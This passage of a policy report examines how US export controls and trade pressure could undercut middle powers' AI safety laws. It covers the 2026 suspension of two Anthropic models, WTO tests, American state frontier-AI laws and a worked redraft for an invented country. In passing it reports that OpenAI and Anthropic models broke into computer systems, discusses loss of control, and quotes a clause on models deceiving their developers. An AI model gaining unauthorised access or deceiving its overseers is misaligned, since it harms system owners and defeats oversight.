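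The government itself responded on 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The amendments would address loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of their twenty jurisdictions, so the UK could be the first of them to have one.

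Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans set no timetable and imposed no obligations on AI developers. She warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, in which case a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI model but the company that built the model would not.

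## Access to American models and chips as leverage

Every government considering an AI safety rule has banks, hospitals and ministries that use American technology. Washington could respond to such a rule by withholding that technology instead of imposing a tariff. In June 2026 it cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced American models, although its stated reason was national security, not foreign regulation.

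### What a supplier can withhold

| Product | How soon customers would notice | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | After months, since installed chips keep working | Very hard for training frontier models, because the best chips are American designs |
| Cloud services | At once | Hard, because moving data and software takes months |
| Frontier models | At once | Fairly easy for routine work, hard where only the best model will do |

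The main legal tool is export control. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad, and can refuse to grant it. It can do this without first investigating a foreign practice or holding a hearing, as USTR normally must under Section 301. Congress has also exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review. The controls cover many chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology.

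Sanctions are another way to cut off access, particularly to cloud services. The Supreme Court ruled out tariffs under IEEPA, but a president can still use that law to block transactions. After Trump sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Europe would find it very hard to cope with a wider cut-off. An article published by WITA, a Washington trade association, cites a 2025 estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market and European providers 15%.

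### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to do this. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 offered similar capabilities to the public with added safeguards.

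The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying with the US order, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

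About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted all the controls. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed beforehand to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the US government.

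The episode was not trade coercion, because neither the order nor Lutnick's explanation for lifting it mentioned a foreign law, and American customers lost access too.

The European Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, Mediafax reported. The Commission also said the order was another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers.

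### What the episode revealed about dependence

European users lost access to the models within hours, and their governments had no say in when it returned. Users could lose access again because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Dependence is most serious in cyber defence. A law firm can draft contracts with a slightly weaker model, but a power company using one may miss a vulnerability that an attacker finds with a better model. When the controls ended, the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with selected organisations.

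Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", and the Commission's later conduct was consistent with this. By the autumn it was questioning Anthropic about break-ins by its models. Wanting access to Mythos evidently didn't prevent this, though it might still influence a decision on a fine.

An export control can also block a safety inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the June order, read literally, would have barred its non-American staff from continuing. If the EU's AI Office had demanded access to Mythos that month to evaluate it, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law, a conflict that a regulator can't resolve by fining the developer.

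### The threat to withhold chips over digital rules

On 25 August 2025, Trump made the clearest link between technology exports and foreign regulation. In a single post, he threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules and said he would restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips".

Four days earlier, the EU and the United States had published a joint statement on their trade deal. Under it, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, as Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* notes. If Trump had carried out his threat against the EU, he would have blocked one of the sales he had just negotiated. No chip restriction over digital rules appears to have followed.

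The threat is more credible against countries that already need American licences for advanced chips, which since 2023 have included the Gulf states and Vietnam. The Commerce Department could delay a licence without giving a reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell a penalty for an AI law from an ordinary security check.

The purpose of the controls is unclear even without a dispute over regulation. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says they could be meant for national security, revenue or industrial policy. This uncertainty makes them a poor bargaining tool, because a government cannot tell which concession would end a restriction. The uncertainty may still make a ministry cautious if it is planning a data centre while drafting an AI law.

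### Pax Silica and its upgrade

Washington also uses cooperation on technology to attract partners. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*. The EU joined in late June 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The order against foreign users of Mythos was still in force then, so membership evidently didn't guarantee access to American models.

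France and several other countries had asked whether joining would limit the EU's regulatory autonomy. According to Newswav, they were particularly concerned about export controls and foreign investment screening. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding.

The United States then proposed a wider economic security pact. On 15 November, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the text. The signatories agreed that protecting "sensitive technologies" and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups.

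The signatories made no commitment to repeal, weaken or avoid AI laws. The closest they came was a proposed working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", a phrase that also appears in the Technology Prosperity Deals. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the working groups could deliver over the next six months, so any text on AI rules might come by mid-2027. South Korea signed while its AI Basic Act was in force, which suggests that Washington did not treat such a law as an obstacle to membership.

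No EU government signed that day. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists three European concerns:

- *Vague definitions.* In the signed text, sensitive technologies include software and knowledge "essential to SI supply chains", where SI means "super intelligence". Model weights would probably qualify. The participants also reaffirm their cooperation against "undue access, influence, or control", and an American official could try to apply those words to an EU inspection. That would be a stretch, since the text is mainly about theft and hostile actors.
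- *The term "superintelligence".* The US government uses it for AI in general because Trump renamed AI by executive order, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. A footnote in the declaration says that some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence. EU law defines "AI system", and a second official term could cause arguments about what the EU's rules cover.
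- *Regulatory autonomy.* A working group's recommendations would not bind the EU, but American officials could quote them against a European rule.

One concrete basis for the worry about export controls is the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would further restrict what the Dutch company ASML can sell to Chinese chipmakers. The Netherlands and France oppose the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

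The resistance may not last. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. It is unclear whether they did.

### When the company, not the state, withholds the model

A developer can also choose to delay a product or keep it out of a country, as Meta and Google have done in Europe. The result is the same for users, but the regulator is in a very different position.

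A company that stays out of a market gives up the revenue from it, so it has a reason to leave only if complying would cost more than it earns there. A regulator can therefore often refuse to give in to a threat to leave. It can also clarify a rule or extend a deadline. If the company stays away, a rival may take its customers. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while the Commission was still waiting for Mythos.

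If the US government blocks access to a model, the developer may still be eager to sell and willing to pass every European test, so the regulator has nothing useful to offer it. The government can also stop all American developers at once, so OpenAI could not replace Anthropic. Any concession would have to satisfy American officials, who might ask for a change in the law that the regulator has no power to make.

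The two cases can overlap. Anthropic chose to limit the first version of Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because of government concerns, according to Axios. A developer that dislikes a European rule could blame a delay on US security concerns. The AI Office should therefore ask whether the company has received a written order and whether it has applied for a licence.

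The June shutdown was expensive partly because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. Suppose a model earns $100 million a week, a fifth of it from Europeans. An order to cut off Europeans would cost the developer $100 million a week if it had to shut the model down everywhere, but only $20 million if it could identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that separate users by nationality. If companies install them, Washington could repeat the order at much lower cost to Americans.

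### What Washington would lose

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American AI. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Asian ministers in August 2025 that "American AI is open for business", according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*. The government has since set up the American AI Exports Program to assemble packages of American AI products for foreign buyers. Washington also restricts exports of chips and models, and *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls its use of these controls "somewhat erratic". A buyer who fears losing access in a political dispute has good reason to hesitate over such a package.

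A cut-off would also lose American companies sales, and some customers would switch to models with openly downloadable weights, many of them Chinese. These models are usually weaker than the best American ones but good enough for much routine work, and no government can remotely switch off a copy that a European company runs on its own computers. A long cut-off would therefore help the Chinese developers that Washington wants to beat.

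This weakens the threat of a lasting ban more than the threat of a short one. Losing a leading model for a few weeks could embarrass a European government before its companies had time to switch.

### Europe's attempt to depend less

European officials worried about dependence before the June order. An economic security paper from December 2025, held by the Council of the EU, warned of export restrictions that "weaponise dependencies". On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software.

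One proposal in the package, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would steer sensitive public-sector work away from providers tied to non-EU countries. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that this could deprive Europe of the best American AI where it matters most. The objection is strongest for cyber defence, but a hospital or ministry may reasonably accept a weaker model if it can be sure of keeping access to it.

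In early December, eight large European companies launched a Tech Creators Coalition in Paris, and 80 firms presented projects worth just over €3 billion, including computing capacity from ASML and Mistral. Those projects are worth less than a tenth of what the EU is to spend on American AI chips. The Commission is also preparing a fund to buy stakes in AI and chip companies, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. These efforts will not replace American frontier models soon.

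The effort could also weaken European AI rules. The coalition's members want looser regulation rather than subsidies, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that Europe would fall behind unless it simplified its rules. ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11%. If Europe comes to rely on Mistral as a fallback in case of an American cut-off, the Commission may find it harder to impose costly safety duties on the company, and would then struggle to justify imposing them on OpenAI.

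## Writing national AI rules that can withstand retaliation

A government that will depend on American models for years can still choose how it words its AI law. The wording can affect both whether the law complies with the country's World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments and whether American officials and voters see it as a charge on American firms.

### The legal test

WTO law treats services and goods separately. Access to a model over the internet is most naturally classified as a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would apply. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers product rules for goods, such as a robot with a model inside.

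| WTO rule | What it requires | How an AI safety rule could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Most-favoured-nation treatment (GATS) | Equal treatment of similar services from all WTO members | It binds American developers and exempts similar Chinese ones |
| National treatment (GATS) | No worse treatment of foreign services than of local ones | It exempts a local developer |
| Market access (GATS) | No quotas on services or suppliers | It bans a whole category of model |
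| Necessity (TBT) | No more restriction of trade than a legitimate aim needs | It demands a full retest where a simple check would do |
| International standards (TBT) | Use of existing standards where they suit the aim | It invents a test although a suitable standard exists |

National treatment and market access obligations apply only in sectors where a country has made commitments. Many countries made them for computer services in the 1990s, and a WTO panel would probably place AI models in that sector, though none has ruled on the question. The rules against discrimination cover a measure's effects as well as its wording, as in the clove cigarette case.

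A rule that breaches the GATS can still be lawful under the agreement's general exceptions. The government has to show three things:

1. *A recognised aim.* The list includes public order, human life and health, and the enforcement of safety laws. A test for help with biological weapons clearly protects human life. Public order requires a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, which a large cyberattack would probably be.
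2. *Necessity.* A panel weighs the importance of the aim, the rule's contribution to it and the harm to trade, then asks whether a milder measure would protect people equally well. The US could propose voluntary testing. The government could reply that a developer can stop voluntary tests whenever it likes.
3. *Even-handed application.* The rule may not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection.

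The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 on Antigua's challenge to American laws against online gambling. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but found that the US had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies that took remote bets on horse races. A country that exempted its own AI company from testing would have the same problem.

A security exception also exists, but it mainly covers military supplies, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel decided it had the power to check whether such an emergency existed. Routine testing of chatbots in peacetime would probably not qualify.

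Winning at the WTO would not stop a tariff either. In 2020 a panel ruled against American Section 301 tariffs on China. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. The legal test is still worth passing, because a country with a sound case will find it easier to win support from other governments.

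### The political test

South Korea's proposed Online Platform Fairness Act is much narrower than the EU's Digital Markets Act. It deals with relations between platforms and their merchants, including contract terms and transparency. Nguyen and Luck of CSIS think the emphasis on fairness was partly an attempt to avoid a confrontation with Washington. American officials called the bill a discriminatory trade barrier anyway and raised it repeatedly in trade talks. Giardini notes that members of Congress also reintroduced a bill in May 2025 that would authorise trade restrictions in response to South Korea's digital competition rules.

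No court applies the political test, so drafters can only guess from past disputes. A rule seems most likely to provoke retaliation if it raises money from American companies, helps a local competitor, or lets an official describe it in one sentence as an attack on America. A frontier AI law will inevitably bind mostly American companies, but its drafters can make sure it raises little money and gives no local firm an advantage.

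### What three American states require

American officials will find it hardest to attack a duty that American developers already have at home. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois with SB 315.

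The table uses the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the text of Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For New York, it uses Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

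| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Model threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
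| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The framework California requires from a developer must cover ten topics, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, responds to them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It sends the state a separate, confidential summary about internal use, normally every three months.

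New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adds a compulsory audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, legislators amended the bill to clarify how audits would protect proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill then passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the lower house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A foreign minister accused of hostility to American firms could point out that no Republican in the Illinois House voted against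 a compulsory audit.

California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, the harm reaches that catastrophic level, or the model deceived its developer in a way that made catastrophe more likely. The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models hurt nobody physically, so California's reporting duty probably did not cover them unless the deception clause applied. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others that also found no duty in California to report near misses.

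### Accepting American documents

A foreign government could accept much of this paperwork as proof of compliance with its own law.

| Foreign duty | What the developer already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published framework | Risks below the state definitions |
| Risk assessment | The public summary for each model | The full assessment and anything the developer blacked out |
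| External evaluation | A statement of outside evaluators' role; from 2028, the Illinois audit | An independent test of the model |
| Incident report | The report to state authorities | A copy for the foreign regulator, and smaller incidents |
| Inspection | Nothing equivalent | The power itself |

In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the framework and disclosure rules and examines its internal controls. A developer could therefore pass without an outsider testing whether its model can help build a weapon.

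The incident report is easier to reuse. According to IRMI, a report to New York gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. California asks for the same information. But a foreign regulator would have to get its copy from the developer. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

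The Illinois General Assembly has written a recognition clause that foreign governments could adapt. It lets a developer declare that it will follow a designated federal rule instead of the state one, provided the federal rule is at least equivalent and requires independent audits. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal rule, and treats a breach of the federal rule as a breach of state law. This last provision is important for a foreign government because it would keep the power to punish breaches of a standard that another authority wrote.

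A US state could also recognize EU rules. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would protect developers from some liability if they met certain safety conditions, which they could do by accepting the EU's safety requirements.

A recognition clause saves developers money and makes the charge of anti-American bias much less plausible, since developers can comply largely with documents written for American states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard. However, the clause has three weaknesses:

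- Congress could override the state laws. A foreign act should therefore copy the duties it relies on into its own text, so that they survive if California's law does not.
- The Trump administration opposes state AI laws too, so citing California may impress Congress and the American public more than the White House.
- Under the GATS, a country that recognises one member's standards must let others show that theirs are equally good. It should accept documents prepared for the EU's Code of Practice, and Chinese ones if they meet the same standard.

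A federal standard would be a better basis for recognition. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. If it passed, other governments could accept those auditors' reports.

### Whom the law covers

Revenue and user thresholds are easy to check but politically risky, as USTR's case against France's digital tax showed. They are also poor measures of danger, because a model with few paying users can still help a user plan an attack.

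A compute threshold is closer to the risk and names no market leader, though it dates quickly. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is roughly what the research group Epoch AI has estimated for language models. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take about a ninth as much in 2028:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

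By then a law with a fixed compute threshold of 10²⁶ would miss new models as capable as those it was written for. A capability threshold avoids this, but the regulator must test a model to know whether the law applies. The sensible compromise is to follow the EU's AI Act, which sets a compute threshold and lets the regulator add unusually capable models below it.

The law should also bind Chinese and domestic developers. This answers the complaint that Europe's rules burden Americans while their Chinese rivals save money, and it makes people safer. But it is harder to enforce, because a Chinese developer may have no local office and anyone can host a model with downloadable weights. If the regulator acts only against companies that are easy to reach, most of its cases will be against Americans. Placing duties on the cloud companies and app stores that distribute the models as well could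 reduce this problem.

### Standards, fines and confidential testing

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) defines regulatory interoperability to include the use of the same standards in several countries' rules. An international standard is a good defence against retaliation because American experts usually help to write it. It could also influence developers through California, which requires a company's safety framework to describe how the company incorporates international standards. But standards for the most severe risks are still immature. Existing AI standards cover management procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can still run a poor test for biological risks. If the law waits for a better standard, companies on the drafting committee can delay the law by delaying the standard.

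Low fines attract less attention but may not deter anyone. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. A government with low fines therefore needs another sanction, such as suspending a model whose developer ignores an order. Illinois offers a partial precedent. From 2027, large developers may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

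Most tests need only prompts, so governments can usually evaluate models confidentially instead of requiring companies to hand over code. Government testers work through a secure connection, ideally testing the model both with and without its usual safeguards, and publish only their general findings. They cannot run the deeper tests that need the weights, and the public has to trust a summary. But a copy of the weights on a government server would attract spies, so collecting weights could make everyone less safe.

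### Regulating users, buyers or damage instead

A government can avoid most of the conflict by regulating the organisations that use AI rather than its developers. For example, it could require banks and hospitals to test the AI systems they use. Most banks and hospitals are local, and the requirement would apply whichever country's model they chose. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should focus on how AI is deployed because they have little chance of controlling how it is developed.

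He is probably right about ordinary failures, such as a system that gives patients bad advice. The approach works less well for severe risks. A hospital cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and rules for deployers do not cover a terrorist with an account. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce certain illegal material.

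Procurement gives a government more influence, but only over developers that want its contracts. A government can refuse to buy any model that has not had an independent safety evaluation, and the GATS rules on national treatment and market access do not apply to government purchases. Countries that have joined the WTO's procurement agreement have further obligations. USTR has objected to South Korean procurement that favoured local suppliers, so the evaluation requirement should apply to every bidder, domestic or foreign.

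Liability law, which lets victims sue after a disaster, is a useful addition to testing but a weak replacement for it. It is neutral, needs no inspectors, and gives developers who expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it. But victims may struggle to prove in court that one model caused an epidemic, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Collecting a foreign judgment from a company whose assets are mostly in California is also difficult.

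### A worked example

Maravia is an invented country of 40 million people. It has a government AI safety institute and a local company that builds smaller models, but no frontier developer. Its parliament is considering an eight-clause bill, which the ministry redrafts after exporters complain.

1. *Scope.* The bill covers companies with worldwide revenue above $1 billion and two million Maravian users. Washington would say that only American companies qualify. The redraft covers "any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or found to have comparable dangerous capabilities". This improves safety, because it includes a powerful model with few local users.
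2. *Local exemption.* Maravian-owned developers are exempt for five years. That is open discrimination, with no safety reason behind it. The ministry deletes the clause. The local company's models are too small to be covered today, but will be if they become dangerous.
3. *Safety framework.* Developers must complete a ministry template in Maravian. They would call this duplication. The redraft accepts a framework written for an American state or the EU, with a short annex on local risks such as an attack on Maravia's power grid. Almost nothing is lost.
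4. *Testing.* The institute must approve each model before release, which can take 90 days. USTR could call this an unreasonable delay. Under the redraft, the developer gives the institute confidential access 30 days before release and needs no approval. The institute may order a delay of up to 14 days if it finds "specific evidence of a severe risk". Here safety suffers, because a slow institute may miss a danger that a full review would have found.
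5. *Code and weights.* Developers must deposit both with the ministry. American officials would object to forced technology transfer and to the risk of theft. The redraft allows testing through prompts, and inspection on the developer's premises during a specific investigation. The institute loses some of its deeper tests, but Maravia no longer has to guard the weights.
6. *Incidents.* Developers must report every malfunction anywhere in the world within 24 hours. They would object to the volume and the foreign reach. The redraft requires a copy of any incident report sent to an American state or the EU. It also requires a report within 72 hours whenever a model "gains unauthorised access to a computer system", even if nobody is hurt. The regulator loses some near misses, but it would hear about break-ins that California's definition probably misses.
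7. *Funding.* A 1% levy on developers' Maravian revenue pays for the institute. In Washington this would look like a digital services tax. The redraft divides the actual cost of supervision among the covered developers, as Illinois does. Safety is unaffected if the fee covers the institute's budget.
8. *Penalties.* Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. For a developer that earns $40 billion worldwide and $200 million in Maravia, the maximum is $2.4 billion, or 12 years of its Maravian revenue. The redraft sets the limit at 3% of Maravian revenue, or $6 million, and lets a court suspend a model after the developer ignores an order. The fine alone would deter very little, so the clause now depends on whether Maravia would really suspend a model that its own companies use.

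Most of the changes in the redraft reduce safety only slightly, and those to scope and the local exemption improve the law. The changes to testing and penalties reduce safety seriously. Washington could still object, because testing remains compulsory and action under Section 301 does not require discrimination. But it would have to argue against the test itself, because the redraft has no levy and does not favour local companies.

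### Does careful drafting reward threats?

Critics of this approach would say that Maravia has done what Washington wanted without facing a tariff. If every ministry removes whatever might annoy USTR, the United States can discourage regulation without imposing any tariffs. The next threat may also target whatever survived the redraft. Bills can be weakened substantially even without tariffs, as happened in New York. The final RAISE Act dropped outside audits, and according to Morrison Foerster, the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

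The reply is that a broad law protects nobody if the government withdraws it. Suppose Maravia's original bill has a 40% chance of surviving American pressure, while the redraft has an 80% chance and keeps 70% of the safety benefit. The expected benefits, as a share of what the original would achieve if it survived, are:

- original bill: 0.4 × 1 = 40%
- redraft: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

With these odds, the redraft is better as long as it keeps more than half of the benefit. Repeated threats, which the critics worry about, could reverse that result. If a second round of pressure removed another 30% of the remaining benefit, the law would keep only 49% of the original. At the same 80% chance of survival, its expected benefit would be about 39%, slightly worse than defending the original law. The argument for redrafting therefore depends on the government making no further concessions after the first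 round. Maravia's ministry should decide in advance which duties it will not trade, and compulsory testing is the obvious candidate.

California's experience favours the narrower law. Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes its successor as narrower, "light-touch" and focused on transparency. That law took effect, two other states adopted much of its wording, and Illinois added the audit requirement that California had left out. A modest law thus became a basis for a stronger one within a year, though the comparison with Maravia is imperfect because none of these states faced a tariff.

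## Joint responses by middle powers

Maravia weakened its testing law on its own after its exporters complained. Other middle powers (states or blocs besides the US and China that are influential enough to affect AI policy) face the same choice. If enough of them kept a testing law, each could be better off than if they all gave in to US pressure. But each would do even better if the others kept theirs while it made a separate deal with the US.

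### A game with ten countries

Suppose Maravia and nine similar countries each require frontier developers to test their models. Each country that keeps the rule provides extra safety worth $0.3 billion a year to each of the ten, because developers take a larger group more seriously and fix their models everywhere. That country also faces an American tariff that costs it $1 billion a year, which it can avoid by dropping the rule.

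| Countries that keep the rule | Yearly result for each country that keeps it | Yearly result for each country that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.0 billion | – |
| 9 | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 | –$0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 0 | – | 0 |

All ten countries would rather have $2 billion each than nothing. But a country that drops the rule saves $1 billion and loses only $0.3 billion, so it gains $0.7 billion whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, all ten drop the rule and end up with nothing.

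USTR's November proposals on overcapacity also give governments a reason to negotiate alone. LB.ua reports that USTR plans to limit the new tariffs to the lower rates that partners have agreed, or will agree, in trade deals. A government that waited to negotiate jointly could therefore miss out on a lower rate.

A separate deal is worth less to a country that may face tariffs anyway, as Canada did after it gave up its digital tax. In the game, a country has no reason to drop the rule if it puts the probability of facing tariffs anyway above 70%. The EU narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from businesses, and the US then said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

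### What would hold the group together

A shared market can prevent its members from making separate deals. No EU member can repeal the AI Act alone, so if the ten countries were in the EU, they would vote on whether all of them kept the rule or none did. They would choose $2 billion over nothing. Digital services taxes lack this protection because they are national, so Trump could aim his June 2026 threat at the EU countries planning one. Washington can still press individual members to vote for a weaker AI Act, but it has to win over many of them.

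Side payments work well if the US threatens one country at a time. If the target gives in, it gains $0.7 billion and the other nine lose $0.3 billion each, or $2.7 billion in total. The nine could pay the target $0.7 billion to hold out, about $78 million each, and still be $2 billion better off than if it gave in. If the US imposed the tariff on all ten at once, payments would only move money between countries with the same loss.

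Automatic joint retaliation protects countries better against separate US threats than against a threat to all of them at once. Suppose ten countries take part, each country's counter-tariffs would cost the US $0.5 billion a year, and the US values the end of each country's test at $0.6 billion. Against a country that retaliates alone, the US risks $0.5 billion to gain $0.6 billion. If all ten retaliate whenever one of them is hit, it risks $5 billion for the same gain. Threatening all ten together would still look worthwhile, because the US would risk the same $5 billion for a possible gain of $6 billion.

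Retaliation also hurts the countries that use it. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) simulated a dispute in which China restricts exports of high-tech equipment to the EU and the EU responds in kind. The EU lost more income than China at every level of restriction, and the EU's trading partners gained slightly by staying out. The result may not apply to a dispute with the United States, which sells Europe different things. But it suggests why governments would have to commit to retaliate before they know which of them will be targeted.

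### The Anti-Coercion Instrument, step by step

The EU already has a procedure for joint retaliation, though little about it is automatic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), sets out four stages:

1. *Examination.* The Commission examines a foreign measure or threat, normally for no more than four months. It considers how severe the pressure is, whether the country has a pattern of interfering in others' decisions, and whether it has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised.
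2. *Determination.* The Council, where the member states vote, decides whether this is coercion, normally within ten weeks. It needs a qualified majority, which Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* gives as at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population.
3. *Engagement.* The Commission asks the country to stop and offers talks, mediation or adjudication. It normally has up to six months to assess whether a response is needed.
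4. *Response.* The Commission picks measures from a list that includes tariffs, export limits, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property. They may not exceed the injury to the EU. A committee of member states votes on them, and if it reaches no qualified majority either way, the Commission may not adopt them as they stand.

The measures can then start up to three months later, to give the other country a last chance to back down. If every stage took its normal maximum, the process would last about 15 months:

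4 + 2.3 + 6 + 3 ≈ 15

These are ceilings, so a determined EU could move much faster.

The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* points out that no single government can veto the ACI, whereas EU sanctions need every member state's approval. But four governments can block it if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland together have about 37%, and all four have a lot to lose in a trade war with the United States.

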